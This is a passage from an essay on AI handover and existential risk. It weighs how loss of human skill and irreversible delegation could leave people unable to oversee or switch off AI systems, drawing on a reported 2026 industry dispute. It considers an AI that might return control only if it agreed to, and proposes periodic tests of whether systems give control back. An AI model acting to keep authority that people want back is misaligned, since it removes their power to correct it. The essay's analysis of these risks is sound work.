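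Loss of skill could still lead to catastrophe in two ways. First, the machines might all fail when nobody knows how to grow food or purify water, so that civilisation collapses. This would be an existential catastrophe only if the survivors never recovered. Second, people might lose the abilities they need to keep control. If they can no longer tell whether a machine has followed their instructions, or imagine wanting anything it hasn't suggested, they will be less likely to take back control, even if nobody seized it. This is another reason to worry more about losing skill in planning and public judgement than in map reading.

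### Delegating a task and giving up the power to take it back

In November 2026, people in the AI industry argued publicly about how much to let AI decide. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. People who hold this view argue that once statistics show driverless cars are safer than human drivers, it is logical for people to drive much less, or not at all. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that we should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

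Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Axios stood by its report. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei distinguished handing over government to AI, which he opposes, from automating particular tasks. He thinks it is clearly desirable in many cases for AI to drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish, although he would slow or stop some uses.

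His distinction is useful, but it doesn't quite match the difference between a harm and a catastrophe. Calculating tax bills is part of government, but a parliament could let AI do it this year and take the work back next year. Surgery is a task, but a society that delegated all of it might have no surgeons after a generation. In judging whether a loss is an existential catastrophe, it matters more whether people could reverse the decision and how long that would take. If a parliament banned human drivers and could repeal the ban, people would have to learn to drive again, but humanity's potential would be untouched.

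The examples that Mills collected from Amodei's earlier remarks differ a good deal by this standard. In February Amodei said that we would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. That is delegation, as long as hospitals and regulators can withdraw the systems. Fully autonomous weapons, which he thought democracies might eventually need if their adversaries deployed them first, are more troubling. A country that gave them up alone might lose a war, so it might not dare to take the decision back even if it had the legal power to do so. Kulveit and colleagues describe this kind of competitive pressure. In a 2024 essay, Amodei sketched one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people. Whether people would keep the power to change course depends on who could alter the rules, and voters would find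 it hard to overrule a system that decided what each of them had to live on.

Some people favour giving up that power. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo 2026) quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned, meaning that it reliably wanted what was good for them. He suggests telling it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Such an AI might well arrange a splendid world, and it might give the decision back if asked, but only if it agreed to. If people had been wrong about its values, or if its values later changed, they would have no way to correct the problem.

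Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks the original Axios report was uncharitable, since people already leave some decisions to AI, as he does when it writes code for him in a session he can end whenever he likes. His more serious point is that the AI companies have no workable alternative to a handover except not building superintelligence. If he is right, the companies' leaders can sincerely promise to keep people in control and still fail.

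The promises are also in dispute. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, infers from Amodei's writing and statements by other Anthropic leaders that the company does support handover. Mowshowitz finds Amodei's denial consistent with his earlier public statements. Amodei accuses his rivals of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different. None of these exchanges establishes whether people could withdraw a particular system once they depended on it.

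Many people in the industry apparently expect a handover without wanting one. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive who opposes a handover, calls this expectation the "silent consensus". He said in a lecture at Harvard that people share it because they sense that a handover is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Believing that a handover is inevitable could help bring one about. People who are sure they will never take a decision back have little reason to keep the means of doing so, and may lose a power that they had merely failed to use.

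People might also keep formal power without being able to use it. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. A parliament in that position could pass a law to switch off the system that runs the banks, but its members would have no idea what would happen next and might not be able to tell whether the system had shut down.

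Such a parliament might believe for decades that it was in charge. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that is already permanent while its subjects still reasonably hope to overthrow it. The catastrophe happens when the dictatorship takes hold, and its subjects find out too late. People who delegate a great deal could find out sooner by taking back some of the work from time to time. A region might run its own hospitals for a month each year, or a parliament might write one budget without AI and see whether the ministries carried it out. An unaided test shows only whether people have the skill, but an exercise like this would also show whether the machines and their owners gave up control when asked. It would not be conclusive, since an owner who meant to keep control could hand over the hospitals for a month and still refuse when people wanted everything back.
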